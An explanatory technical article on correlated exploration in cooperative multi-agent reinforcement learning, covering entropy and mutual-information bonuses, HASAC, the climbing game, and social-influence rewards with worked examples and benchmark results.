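# Correlated exploration in multi-agent reinforcement learning: rewarding agents whose actions can be predicted from one another

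## Joint actions, entropy and mutual information

Correlated exploration is a way of training several artificial agents to work as a team. Agents that learn by trial and error have to vary their behaviour, and usually each agent does so at random, independently of the others. In correlated exploration, the agents still act partly at random, but their random choices depend on one another, so an observer who saw one agent's action could make a good guess at what its teammate did at the same moment. Training algorithms typically encourage this dependence by adding a bonus to the task's reward when a learned model can predict one agent's action from another's. Researchers disagree about how to reward such dependence, and some doubt that it needs a reward at all.

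### Learning as a team

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) sets out in full the standard model for a team of such agents. At each time step the environment is in a *state*, which is a complete description of the situation, such as the position and speed of every player on a football pitch. Each agent receives an *observation*, which usually covers only part of the state. Its *policy* maps what it has observed so far to an action, or to probabilities over the available actions. All agents act at once, and the combination of their actions is the *joint action*. The state and the joint action determine the probability of each possible next state and produce one *team reward*, which every agent shares.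 The agents aim to maximise their total reward, often with later rewards discounted by a factor γ just below 1.

Most current methods use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, which normally takes place in a simulator, the algorithm may use the true state and every agent's observations and actions. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations. Many algorithms use the extra information available in training to train a critic, a network that estimates future reward from all the agents' observations and actions. The critic guides the agents' policies during training and is then discarded. A model that predicts one agent's action from another's can also be discarded after training.

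Amato also notes that a team problem of this kind always has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic. Agents that share a reward therefore need randomness only for exploration, and the question is which kind of randomness helps them find a good joint policy soonest.

### Why separate randomness misses joint actions

If each of n agents has k actions, the team has kⁿ joint actions. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, and ten such agents have ten billion. Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *MAVEN*, name this exponential growth as one of the two main obstacles to using multi-agent systems in the real world. Amato points out that if the agents choose one after another, each knowing the earlier choices, the numbers of actions add instead of multiplying, so five agents with ten actions each weigh 50 options in total. This requires the agents to communicate,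 or a central controller to run them, after training as well as during it.

This growth does the most harm when agents explore separately. *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes the simplest exploration rule, ε-greedy, in which an agent takes the action it currently rates best with probability 1−ε and otherwise picks at random. Suppose three agents with ten actions each follow this rule with ε = 0.1, and the one good joint action requires each of them to do something it does not yet rate best. Each agent picks its part with probability 0.01, so the team finds the joint action about once in a million steps. Until then, a critic that sees everything does not help. *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Barde and colleagues, 2019) argues that centralised critics in general can steer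 agents towards a rewarding collective action only after the agents have found it by chance.

Roy and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small game in which two agents act as the two wheels of a vehicle on a row of positions that ends in a goal. The agents lose one point per step. Each chooses left or right, and the vehicle moves only if both choose the same direction. If they flip separate fair coins, the vehicle stays still on half the steps on average. With ten wheels that all had to match, separate coins would agree on average once in 512 steps, whereas a single shared coin would move the vehicle every time.

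Roy and colleagues gave the second agent a hard-coded translator, which turned its two actions into "agree with the first agent" and "disagree with it". Simple learners then solved the game much faster. Roy and colleagues attribute this to the second agent learning from less noisy evidence, since disagreeing now always leaves the vehicle in place. While both agents choose at random, the translated actions are exactly as independent as the originals, so the speed-up does not come from the opening random steps. The actions become dependent once the second agent has settled on agreeing, and from then on it follows every variation the first agent tries.

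Separate randomness also has a limit that no tuning removes. Let the first agent choose left with probability p and the second with probability q, independently. Then

P(left, left) × P(right, right) = P(left, right) × P(right, left),

because both sides equal p(1−p)q(1−q). A pair that regularly tries both of the matching joint actions must regularly try the mismatched ones too. Agents whose choices depend on one another escape this constraint.

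### Measuring dependence in bits

The tools for measuring such dependence come from information theory, which Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, founded in 1948. *Entropy* measures how uncertain a random choice is:

H(a) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where the sum runs over the possible actions and p(a) is the probability of each. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and a choice with a certain outcome has none. *Conditional entropy*, H(a₂|a₁), is the uncertainty that remains on average about the second agent's action for an observer who already knows the first agent's. *Mutual information* is the difference that this knowledge makes. In a given state s,

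I(a₁;a₂|s) = H(a₁|s) + H(a₂|s) − H(a₁,a₂|s) = H(a₂|s) − H(a₂|a₁,s).

The two forms agree because the uncertainty about a pair of actions, H(a₁,a₂|s), equals the uncertainty about one action plus the uncertainty that remains about the other once the first is known. Mutual information is symmetric, so each agent's action gives the same amount of information about the other's.

If two agents with two actions each choose by flipping separate fair coins, each agent's action has 1 bit of entropy. The four joint actions are equally likely, so the joint action has 2 bits, and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits. If both agents use the same coin flip, each agent's action taken alone still has 1 bit of entropy. Only two joint actions now occur, each half the time, so the joint action has 1 bit and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

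| How the two agents choose | Entropy of each agent's action | Entropy of the joint action | Entropy of one action given the other | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fair coins | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| One shared fair coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fair coins that match nine times in ten | 1 | 1.47 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Both always go left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A mutual information reward encourages an agent to vary its actions while keeping them predictable from its partner's. The last row of the table shows why both parts are necessary. Two agents that always go left are perfectly predictable from one another, but their mutual information is zero because there is no uncertainty to remove. A bonus for predictability alone would be highest for such a pair. The first term, H(a₂|s), keeps them exploring.

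By the same formula, if the agents' individual entropies are fixed, each bit of mutual information reduces the entropy of the joint action by one bit. Agents that share a coin try fewer combinations of actions than agents with separate coins, so correlated exploration relies on the skipped combinations being the poor ones. Mutual information does not measure whether they are. If the second wheel of Roy and colleagues' vehicle always did the opposite of the first, the pair would still earn the full bit, but the vehicle would never leave its starting position. The task reward therefore has to determine which kind of dependence the agents learn.

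Conditioning on the state also matters because it excludes dependence that the state already explains. For example, if two drivers at a junction both stop when the light is red and both go when it is green, one driver's behaviour predicts the other's well across many visits. Once the colour of the light is known, one driver's action gives no further information about the other's, so the conditional mutual information is zero.

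### Why the bonus can be worth nothing

The natural next step is to add mutual information to the reward. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *A Variational Approach to Mutual Information-Based Coordination for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the resulting objective for a joint policy π as

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( rₜ + α Σ I(aᵢ;aⱼ|sₜ) ) ],

where rₜ is the team reward at step t, the inner sum runs over pairs of different agents, and α sets how much the bonus counts against the task.

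The bonus has no effect on ordinary decentralised policies. If each agent's action depends only on the state and on the agent's private randomness, the probability of a joint action is a product, π₁(a₁|s) × π₂(a₂|s). The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the joint entropy is H(a₁|s) + H(a₂|s) and the mutual information is zero. No adjustment to either policy can therefore raise the bonus, and Kim and colleagues observe that the objective reduces to the ordinary one, with the team reward alone. In the table, such agents can reach only rows like the first, or rows with less individual variation.

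There is therefore no dependence to reward unless something links the agents. Either they act in turn, so that one sees another's action before choosing, or they all condition their actions on a shared random signal.

A small linear model in an appendix to the same work shows what the shared signal changes. Reduced to actions that are single numbers, it gives agent i the action

aᵢ = fᵢ(oᵢ) + wᵢz + nᵢ,

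where fᵢ(oᵢ) is its reaction to its own observation, nᵢ is private noise, z is the shared signal and wᵢ is a weight that the agent learns. The covariance of the two actions in a given state is w₁w₂ times the variance of z. The private noise makes each agent more varied and adds nothing to the covariance. Weights of the same sign push the agents in the same direction, and weights of opposite sign push them in opposite directions, so training can shape the kind of dependence as well as its strength. If either weight is zero, the agents are back to separate coins.

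### Where the term comes from

Kim and colleagues call their objective one implementation of correlated exploration, a concept they credit to *MAVEN*. The same group had already used the phrase, with the same credit, in a 2020 preprint, *A Maximum Mutual Information Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues). There they reason that the entropy part of their bonus promotes individual exploration while the predictability part ties the agents' actions together. The phrase does not occur in *MAVEN*, where Mahajan and colleagues write of "committed" exploration, in which a team holds to one joint way of behaving for a whole episode, and of exploring in a coordinated manner. Kim and colleagues note that *MAVEN* rewards mutual information between a shared signal and the team's whole trajectory, while their own objective rewards it between the agents' simultaneous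 actions.

"Coordinated exploration" is a broader term than "correlated exploration" and covers any way agents take account of one another's search, including ways that send them in different directions. Mahajan and colleagues cite earlier work under that name in which many learners, each in its own copy of the environment, receive different random seeds so that together they explore more. Amato treats how much agents should coordinate as an open design question, since some tasks require them to behave very similarly and others differently.

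Agents can divide up a search without any correlation between their actions. Suppose two robots search a house, and one always takes the ground floor while the other always takes the upper floor. Their search is perfectly coordinated, but the mutual information between their choices of floor is zero because neither choice ever varies. If a shared coin flip decided each time which robot went upstairs, the mutual information would be 1 bit, but the robots would search the house no better. From here on, correlated exploration means that the agents' actions vary and are statistically dependent, whether the dependence makes the agents match or differ.

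Researchers have also used mutual information for other purposes, depending on the variables they measure it between. *Settling Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordinated Exploration by Novelty Sharing* (2024) tabulates several. Rewarding mutual information between two agents' actions encourages coordination. Rewarding it between an agent's trajectory and its identity number encourages diversity, because the reward is highest when an observer can tell from the behaviour which agent it is watching. The paper's own method uses mutual information between an agent's action and the novelty a teammate later accumulates, which rewards the agent for helping others reach unfamiliar situations.

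There are five main views on whether and how to reward dependence between agents. One is that each agent should just earn a bonus for its own entropy, and that the shared reward will bring about whatever coordination the task needs. Another is to reward an agent for influencing its teammates' actions. Kim and colleagues reward agents whose simultaneous actions are predictable from one another. Mahajan and colleagues use a shared signal to select a plan for the whole team. The last view is that dependence helps in some situations and does harm in others, so an algorithm should reward it selectively.

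## The case for independent entropy bonuses

The simplest of the five views is that a bonus for each agent's own entropy is enough. The approach comes from single-agent learning and is easy to adopt, because the agents need no shared signal and no extra network to predict actions, and the designer sets only one coefficient.

### Reward plus randomness

An agent that maximises reward alone tends to stop varying its behaviour once one course of action looks best. Maximum-entropy learning counters this by making randomness part of what the agent maximises:

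J(π) = E[ Σₜ ( rₜ + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ],

where H(π(·|sₜ)) is the entropy of the agent's policy in the current state and the coefficient α, called the temperature, sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. With α at zero this is ordinary reinforcement learning. With α above zero the agent keeps some probability on every action and puts more on the actions with higher estimated value. The best-known algorithm of this kind is soft actor-critic. Its critic estimates future reward plus future entropy, and its policy shifts towards choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(value/α).

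The most direct way to extend this to a team is to let each agent run its own soft actor-critic and to give them a centralised critic. The team then maximises

J(π) = E[ Σₜ ( rₜ + α Σᵢ H(πᵢ(·|sₜ)) ) ].

When agents choose independently, the sum of their individual entropies is the entropy of the joint action, so the bonus is highest when the team tries every joint action equally often.

Simultaneous updates can keep agents from coordinating. Suppose one wheel's policy in Roy and colleagues' vehicle favours left and the other's favours right. Each agent would do best to switch if the other's policy stayed fixed, but if both switch at once, they still disagree.

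### Updating one agent at a time

*Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhong et al., 2023) avoids this clash by updating the agents in sequence. Its algorithm, heterogeneous-agent soft actor-critic (HASAC), draws a random order in each round. The first agent improves its policy against the others' current policies, and each later agent improves against the new policies of the agents before it and the old policies of the rest. In the wheel example, the first wheel switches, and the second then has no reason to switch.

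For finite sets of actions and exact value estimates, Liu and colleagues prove that no round lowers the objective and that the policies converge to a *quantal response equilibrium*. This is a set of policies in which no agent can raise the objective, entropy included, by changing its own policy alone. In such an equilibrium each agent's policy has the form

πᵢ(aᵢ|s) ∝ exp( E[Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] / α ),

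where Q is the critic's estimate, a₋ᵢ stands for the teammates' actions, and the expectation averages over what the teammates currently do. The guarantee does not extend to the best joint policy for the team. A game can have several such equilibria, and the starting point and the temperature decide which one the agents reach.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two agents each choose A, B or C. The pair earns 5 for (A,A), 10 for (B,B), 20 for (C,C) and −20 for any mismatch. Both agents start by choosing A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, as if early learning had found a tolerable option. With such a partner, A earns −5 on average, C −12 and B −14. The current policy averages −8.2, so a learner that maximises reward alone raises the probability of A until both agents always choose it.

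At a temperature of 1, HASAC does the same, since its first update puts 99.9% of the first agent's choices on A. At a temperature of 10, the first update lowers that agent's share of A to 53% and raises its share of C to 26%. The second agent then updates to 44% on A and 34% on C. When the first agent updates again, C becomes its most likely action, and the pair then moves to (C,C).

Liu and colleagues report that the agents settle on (C,C) every time at a temperature of 5, 91% of the time at 10, and 56% of the time at 15. At 15 they choose different actions on about two steps in five and earn roughly 3 per step, less than the 5 they would earn by always choosing (A,A). The equilibrium condition does not single out the good outcome either, since at a temperature of 5 it holds both for a pair that nearly always plays (C,C) and for a pair that nearly always plays (A,A).

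### Results on larger tasks

Liu and colleagues compared HASAC with other methods on 35 tasks from six benchmarks, including simulated robot hands, robot bodies whose joints are divided among agents, and football. HASAC did best on 31. Eight of the tasks were battles from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which each agent controls one unit in a video game. The table gives median win rates in per cent for HASAC, FOP and MAPPO. FOP also maximises reward plus entropy, but it builds its critic from separate estimates for each agent. MAPPO is a version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move a policy, with a centralised critic.

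| Battle | HASAC | FOP | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8m vs 9m | 97.5 | 23.4 | 87.5 |
| 5m vs 6m | 90.0 | 46.9 | 75.0 |
| 3s5z | 100.0 | 93.0 | 96.9 |
| 10m vs 11m | 95.0 | 12.5 | 96.9 |
| MMM2 | 97.5 | 37.5 | 93.8 |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z | 82.5 | 0.0 | 70.0 |
| corridor | 90.0 | 0.0 | 97.5 |
| 6h vs 8z | 95.0 | 0.0 | 85.0 |

FOP uses the same entropy bonus as HASAC but learns differently, and its failures show that the bonus is not sufficient by itself. HASAC also reuses old experience, which MAPPO discards after each round of updates, and this alone could explain some of HASAC's lead over MAPPO. The cleanest test of the entropy term is an ablation on one robot task, in which four agents control a four-legged body. Liu and colleagues replaced the learned randomness with deterministic policies plus a fixed amount of noise. This version earned less reward and varied more from run to run.

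MAPPO's results also support this view. PPO implementations normally include a small entropy bonus for each agent's policy, and nothing in MAPPO rewards agents for depending on one another. It still won at least 70% of its games in every battle and outperformed HASAC in two of them. *Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues, 2025) includes MAPPO and IPPO, its counterpart without a centralised critic, among its baselines because earlier comparisons had found both strong. Any method that adds a predictability term has to beat these simple learners. The most direct test is the comparison, discussed later, of Kim and colleagues' method with an entropy-only learner. Another argument for independent bonuses is a theorem connecting high entropy with compatibility between separately trained partners.

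### The climbing game

The main objection concerns the average inside the equilibrium formula. Each agent values an action by what it earns on average over the teammates' behaviour, and while the teammates are still exploring, that average can point the wrong way. A standard illustration is the climbing game, in which two agents choose once and share the payoff:

| | Second agent plays A | Second agent plays B | Second agent plays C |
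|---|---|---|---|
| First agent plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| First agent plays B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| First agent plays C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint action is (A,A). But if the second agent chooses uniformly at random, the first agent earns an average of (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3 from A, −5.7 from B and 1.7 from C. Likewise, if the first agent chooses at random, the second earns an average of −6.3 from A, −7.7 from B and 3.7 from C. Both agents therefore drift towards C. Researchers call this *relative overgeneralisation*, in which agents prefer an action that does fairly well with most of their partner's actions to one that does very well with the right partner action but badly with the others.

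Starting from (C,C), where the payoff is 5, the first agent can raise it to 6 by switching to B, and the second can then raise it to 7 by doing the same. At (B,B), neither agent gains by switching alone. Either one would get −30 by trying A, and both must switch to A together to get 11. If the partner divides its other choices equally between B and C, A is the first agent's best action only when the partner plays A more than about 61% of the time.

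(A,A) is easy to find, since two uniformly random agents play it once in nine attempts on average, and a centralised critic soon learns that it pays 11. But each agent's update weights that payoff by the probability that its partner will play A, so knowing the joint payoffs accurately does not protect the agents from the misleading average.

An entropy bonus can make this worse, because it pushes both partners towards uniformly random play, against which A looks bad. In the climbing game, HASAC's update with a temperature of 1 and a uniform start leads to (B,B) most of the time. With a temperature of 10, both agents choose C more often than any other action. Liu and colleagues' game avoids the problem because all its mismatches carry the same penalty. C, the best action in that game, also has the highest average reward against a uniformly random partner (−6.7, compared with −10 for B and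 −11.7 for A), so extra randomness helps the agents find it. HASAC's success there therefore gives little reason to expect success in games where the best action is also the riskiest.

Correlating the agents' actions changes both their average reward and what they learn. Suppose that both agents play A half the time and B half the time. If each flips its own coin, the four combinations are equally likely and the pair earns (11 − 30 − 30 + 7)/4 = −10.5 on average. If they share one coin, they play only (A,A) and (B,B) and earn 9 on average. With separate coins, the first agent averages −9.5 when it plays A and −11.5 when it plays B, while switching to C would earn 0, so it abandons both A and B. With a shared coin, A earns 11 and B earns 7, so the agents can see that A is better.

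Each agent has exactly 1 bit of entropy in both cases, so the bonus for individual entropy is the same for the mixture that earns 9 and the one that earns −10.5. A bonus for dependence would not be enough on its own, as the two wheels showed, because a pair that always mismatched A and B would earn the full bit and lose 30 every time.

### What the two-wheel vehicle adds

Roy and colleagues' vehicle, which moves only when its two wheels agree, shows a milder cost of separate randomness. Their hard-coded translator leaves the first wheel's action a₁ alone and replaces the second wheel's action a₂ with

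a₂′ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂),

where 0 means right and 1 means left. Choosing 1 therefore means "agree" and choosing 0 means "disagree". Roy and colleagues measured the resulting speed-up with tabular Q-learning, in which each agent keeps a table of the estimated value of each of its actions in each position, and averaged the learning curves over 20 random seeds.

The noise reduction to which they attribute the speed-up can be measured in bits. In the original game, while the first agent chooses at random, each of the second agent's actions moves the vehicle half the time and leaves it still the other half, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. With the translator, "disagree" has no uncertainty, but "agree" still has 1 bit because the first agent's choice determines whether the vehicle goes forward or back. Since the uncertainty disappears for only one of the two actions, the noise reduction explains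 only part of the speed-up. The first agent also benefits, because once its partner mostly agrees, its own choice alone decides where the vehicle goes.

In this game, going right beats going left even against a partner that chooses at random, because it sometimes carries the vehicle towards the goal. Averaging over the partner's actions therefore doesn't mislead the agent. The experiment is evidence that separate randomness slows learning, but it leaves open whether independent agents would eventually learn to reach the goal. The translator also reads the first agent's action at the moment the second one acts, which decentralised agents cannot do.

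### Exploration that undoes cooperation

*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) tests whether unstructured randomness can damage cooperation as well as delay it. In the experiment, 900 agents on a grid each play a Prisoner's Dilemma with their four neighbours. Mutual cooperation pays each player 1 and mutual defection pays 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 + D, and the cooperator gets −D. All agents share one value network and explore by a softmax rule, which picks higher-valued actions more often and becomes more random as its temperature rises. The temperature falls steadily over 95,000 training steps. Learning then stops, and Weng and Lee measure cooperation over 5,000 further steps at the same low temperature in every condition.

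Across 30 seeds per setting, cooperation fell steadily as early exploration became stronger and as D rose. The drop caused by exploration persisted after the exploration ended. With stronger early exploration, the gap between the trained networks' estimated values for cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero, so the agents were nearly indifferent between the two.

Weng and Lee trace the problem to the shared network and to what the agents can observe, and two of their experiments support this. When they split the population into ten groups with separate networks, the decline partly reversed at high exploration, although these agents cooperated much less to begin with. When they added the current temperature and a measure of training progress to each agent's observation, cooperation held steady and rose slightly as exploration increased.

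The study bears on entropy bonuses only indirectly. Its randomness comes from the action-selection rule, with no bonus in the objective. Its agents also pursue individual payoffs, and defection always gives a higher payoff, an incentive that is absent in a team with a shared reward. The finding that a population can learn the wrong values while its members are exploring, and keep them afterwards, still applies.

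*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) studies a task closer to teamwork. Two agents on a small grid share one key. Each earns a small reward for opening its own door, and both earn a larger one if both doors open. For that to happen, the first agent to use the key must drop it for the other, which cannot observe the drop. In the first experiment, all nine algorithms obtained the collective reward less often than agents acting at random. The nine included MAPPO, IPPO and MAVEN. MAVEN's agents explore with a shared signal, so this failure is not limited to agents that explore independently.

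Simple policy-gradient agents, which directly raise the probability of actions that preceded high reward, could solve the task once they observed their own previous action. When Malenfant and Richards added an entropy bonus, these agents still reached fairly high success, but their results varied as much as before except in the earliest episodes. Among the agents with the bonus, policy entropy and collective success had a correlation of −0.89. This is weak evidence that entropy does harm, because policies usually become less random as agents master a task, so entropy would fall as success rose even if the bonus had no effect. In another experiment, Malenfant and Richards kept several of the failing algorithms random for longer. The success rate of these algorithms rose slightly, although the PPO agents' total reward fell.

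### Annealing and adaptive weights

Annealing, which starts with a high temperature and lowers it during training, does not fix these failures. It is the simplest remedy if, as defenders of independent exploration can argue, the agents had too much randomness or had it at the wrong time. Weng and Lee already annealed the temperature, and their agents were still less cooperative when it started higher. In the climbing game with HASAC's update, a pair that starts at a temperature of 10 comes to favour C, then moves to (B,B) when the temperature drops to 1. The averages formed under the early noise determine where the agents settle, even after the noise is gone.

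A more refined reply is to let the weight respond to learning. Liu and colleagues tune the temperature automatically in some of their experiments, and an earlier method called ADER learns a separate entropy coefficient for each agent. Oh, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the weight on a novelty bonus, which pays an agent for reaching states far from those it has already visited in the episode. The overall weight falls along a smooth curve as the team's return rises. Each agent's share then depends on how reliable its bonus has been, measured by

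quality = mean² / (mean² + variance),

where the mean and variance are those of the agent's recent bonuses. An agent whose bonus fluctuates a great deal explores less, down to a tenth of the common weight, and an agent with a steady bonus explores up to twice as much.

Across seven tasks with ten seeds each, this method had the highest return or statistically tied for it. The weight also matters. In a battle with 27 agents on the team, performance collapsed with a fixed weight of 0.3 but stayed stable with the adaptive method. A fixed weight of 0.1 did as well as the adaptive method, which on that task mainly saved the trouble of finding a good value.

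This only partly supports entropy bonuses. When Oh and colleagues replaced their novelty bonus with an entropy reward in a task where eight agents must pass through a narrow gap, all the agents received nearly equal quality scores and the team's return became strongly negative. Adaptation also loses some of the simplicity that made the approach attractive, since the full method has ten settings instead of one coefficient.

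Schäfer and colleagues keep the agents independent but change where they explore. They argue that random exploration wastes the most effort in states where several agents must act together, as when two robots have to lift a heavy object at the same moment. Each agent in their method trains several value networks and, while exploring, chooses the action with the highest

average estimate + β × (standard deviation of the estimates),

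where β sets how strongly disagreement between the networks attracts the agent. An action whose reward depends on a partner's choice produces varied rewards, so the networks disagree about it and the agent tries it more often. Over 21 tasks with a common reward, this raised performance by 60% for independent Q-learners, and by 47% and 538% for two methods that split a team value into individual parts. In the climbing game the same rule would draw each agent towards A and B, whose payoffs vary most, but nothing in it would make the two agents choose A at the same moment.

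## The case for rewarding influence on other agents' actions

An entropy bonus encourages each agent to vary its actions independently. An influence reward gives an agent additional reward when its action changes what a teammate does. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known version in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that coordination probably requires influence, since two agents moving an object together must each respond strongly to what the other does.

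### How the reward works

Take an influencer, agent k, and a listener, agent j, whose policy receives k's action as an input alongside j's own observation. At each time step the calculation has four parts:

1. Agent k acts, and j's policy assigns a probability to each of j's possible responses.
2. The algorithm swaps k's action for others that k could have taken, holds everything else fixed, and records how j's probabilities would have changed.
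3. It averages j's probabilities over k's possible actions, weighting each by how likely k was to choose it. This average is j's policy as it would look to an observer who could not see k.
4. It pays k according to how far j's actual response lies from the average.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. With several listeners, k earns

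cₖ = Σⱼ D[ p(aⱼ|aₖ,s) ‖ p(aⱼ|s) ], where D[p‖q] = Σ p(a) log₂( p(a)/q(a) ).

Agent k's reward is αe + βc, where e is its reward from the environment, c is its reward for influencing other agents' actions, and α and β are weights. Another agent normally earns nothing for responding to k, so it has a reason to respond only when k's action helps it earn its own reward.

For a small case, let k move on a quarter of all steps and stay still on the rest. The listener can go to an orchard or remain at a river. It goes to the orchard with probability 0.9 when k moves and 0.1 when k stays still, which averages out at 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. The payments are

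- for moving: 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.7) ≈ 1.15 bits
- for staying still: 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.3) + 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.7) ≈ 0.17 bits

Agent k therefore earns 0.25 × 1.15 + 0.75 × 0.17 ≈ 0.41 bits per step on average. This equals the mutual information between the two actions, since the listener's choice has 0.88 bits of entropy when k's action is unknown and 0.47 bits when it is known, a difference of 0.41.

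The match holds in general. Mutual information is an average over pairs of actions, and each pair's probability is p(aₖ|s) × p(aⱼ|aₖ,s). Collecting the terms that share the same aₖ gives

I(aₖ;aⱼ|s) = Σ p(aₖ|s) D[ p(aⱼ|aₖ,s) ‖ p(aⱼ|s) ],

which is the payment for each of k's actions, weighted by how often k takes it. Jaques and colleagues pay the separate amounts instead of the average so that k can learn which of its actions had the effect.

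In the example, the bonus for moving is nearly seven times the bonus for staying still, so it pushes k to move more often. Once k moves on half the steps, both actions receive 0.53 bits and the bonus no longer favours either. As with any mutual information reward, the bonus would fall to zero if k never varied its behaviour, and it would be just as high if the listener avoided the orchard whenever k moved.

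### Acting first, or predicting the next step

Actions chosen independently would have no mutual information to reward, so the basic version of social influence makes agents choose in turn. Because two agents cannot each respond to the other's action within the same step, Jaques and colleagues divide the agents into influencers, who act first, and listeners. An influencer cannot be influenced, and at least one agent must be a listener.

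This version has two further drawbacks. The training algorithm needs access to the listener's policy network to compute the alternatives. The listener also has to see the influencer's action before choosing its own, both during and after training, so execution is not fully decentralised.

Jaques and colleagues use a *model of other agents* to remove the division of roles. Each agent trains a second network to predict every other agent's next action from the current actions and its own view of the world. This network learns only from observed behaviour, so no agent needs access to another's network or rewards. To compute its influence reward, agent k feeds the network alternatives to its own action and measures how much the prediction for another agent j changes. The effect arrives one step later, so every agent can influence every other. Predictions are less accurate for agents out of sight,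 so k earns the reward only while j is in view. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that this may encourage agents to stay close together.

The basic version rewards dependence between aₖ and aⱼ at the same time step, while the model-based version rewards dependence between k's action now and j's action at the next step. For example, Roy and colleagues' two-wheel vehicle moves only when both wheels choose the same direction. Suppose the first wheel flips a fair coin at every step and the second copies the first wheel's previous choice. The first wheel's current action then fully determines the second wheel's next one, so the influence is a full bit. But their choices at any one step are independent, so the vehicle moves on only half the steps, as it would if each wheel flipped its own coin. Delayed influence does help if the first wheel rarely changes direction. If it switches on one step in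 ten, the second wheel matches it on nine steps in ten.

An agent can also influence another agent's action one step later by changing the environment. To test the influence reward, Jaques and colleagues trapped one agent in a box and let the other either open the box or eat from an unlimited supply of apples. Agents without the reward never opened the box once their behaviour had settled. Agents with it opened the box in 88% of episodes, usually within the first few steps.

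### Cleanup and Harvest

The main experiments use two games for five agents. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents clean a river, and an agent cannot pick apples while it cleans. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when more apples remain nearby, so greedy picking destroys the supply. Each agent earns a reward of 1 for every apple it collects itself. It can also fire a beam, which lowers its own reward by 1 and the reward of any agent it hits by 50. Both games are social dilemmas, because an agent gains in the short run by leaving others to clean or to limit their picking. A gain in total reward may therefore come from overcoming selfishness as well as from finding good joint actions. A team with a shared reward only has to find good joint actions.

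All agents learned with A3C, an actor-critic algorithm that gathers experience in many parallel copies of the game. Jaques and colleagues ran three experiments, with five random seeds per setting:

- **Basic influence.** The comparisons were plain A3C and a "visible actions" baseline, whose agents could see one another's actions but earned nothing for influence. Seeing actions helped, and the influence reward eventually helped significantly more in both games.
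- **Influence through messages.** Each agent also sent a symbol that the others received at the next step, and earned the bonus when its symbol changed another agent's action. The baseline agents had the same channel but trained it on environmental reward alone. The influence agents learned faster and earned more for most of training.
- **Model of other agents.** An ablated version trained the same predictive network but paid nothing for influence. Learning to predict others improved on plain A3C, and adding the reward improved results further.

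The best earlier result in the supplement's list of final collective rewards came from inequity aversion, which penalises an agent when its reward differs too much from the rest of the group's. Unlike the influence versions, it requires agents to see one another's rewards.

| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A3C | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion (earlier best) | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | 190 | 1073 |
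| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a model of other agents | 392 | 588 |

Every influence version beat plain A3C, but none beat the best earlier result in both games. The model-based version beat it only in Cleanup, and the other two beat it only in Harvest. The table omits the ablated models, so the evidence that the influence reward itself matters, beyond the extra information or the extra network, comes from the learning curves.

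Those curves come from the best settings in a random search. Jaques and colleagues also plot the five best settings for each model, and the influence agents still lead. They discarded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because having one fewer harvester makes the apple supply easier to sustain and inflates the total reward. The influence agents also led when Jaques and colleagues weighted total reward by how equally the agents shared it.

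The reward is less closely tied to mutual information in the best-performing runs than in the derivation. The best basic agents in Cleanup used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, whose average is not mutual information, and the listeners also earned a bonus. But those in Harvest used pointwise mutual information, whose average is mutual information.

### What the influencers learned

In a high-scoring Cleanup run with a single influencer, the other agents kept moving at random while they waited for apples, but the influencer moved only when it was pursuing one. When it set off towards an apple outside a teammate's view, the teammate could infer that the apple was there. When it stayed still, an agent cleaning the river could infer that no apples had grown yet. The reward had made the influencer's behaviour less random than its teammates' and more informative. Jaques and colleagues compare this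 to the waggle dance of bees and report a similar effect in Harvest. These are selected successful runs, so they don't establish how often the reward produces this behaviour.

When agents sent explicit messages, an agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps. Jaques and colleagues attribute this to the listener's freedom to ignore messages that don't help it. In those high-influence steps, the messages carried clear information about the listener's next action, while agents trained without the influence reward showed almost no such link. In Cleanup, the best setting trained the message policy on the influence reward alone.

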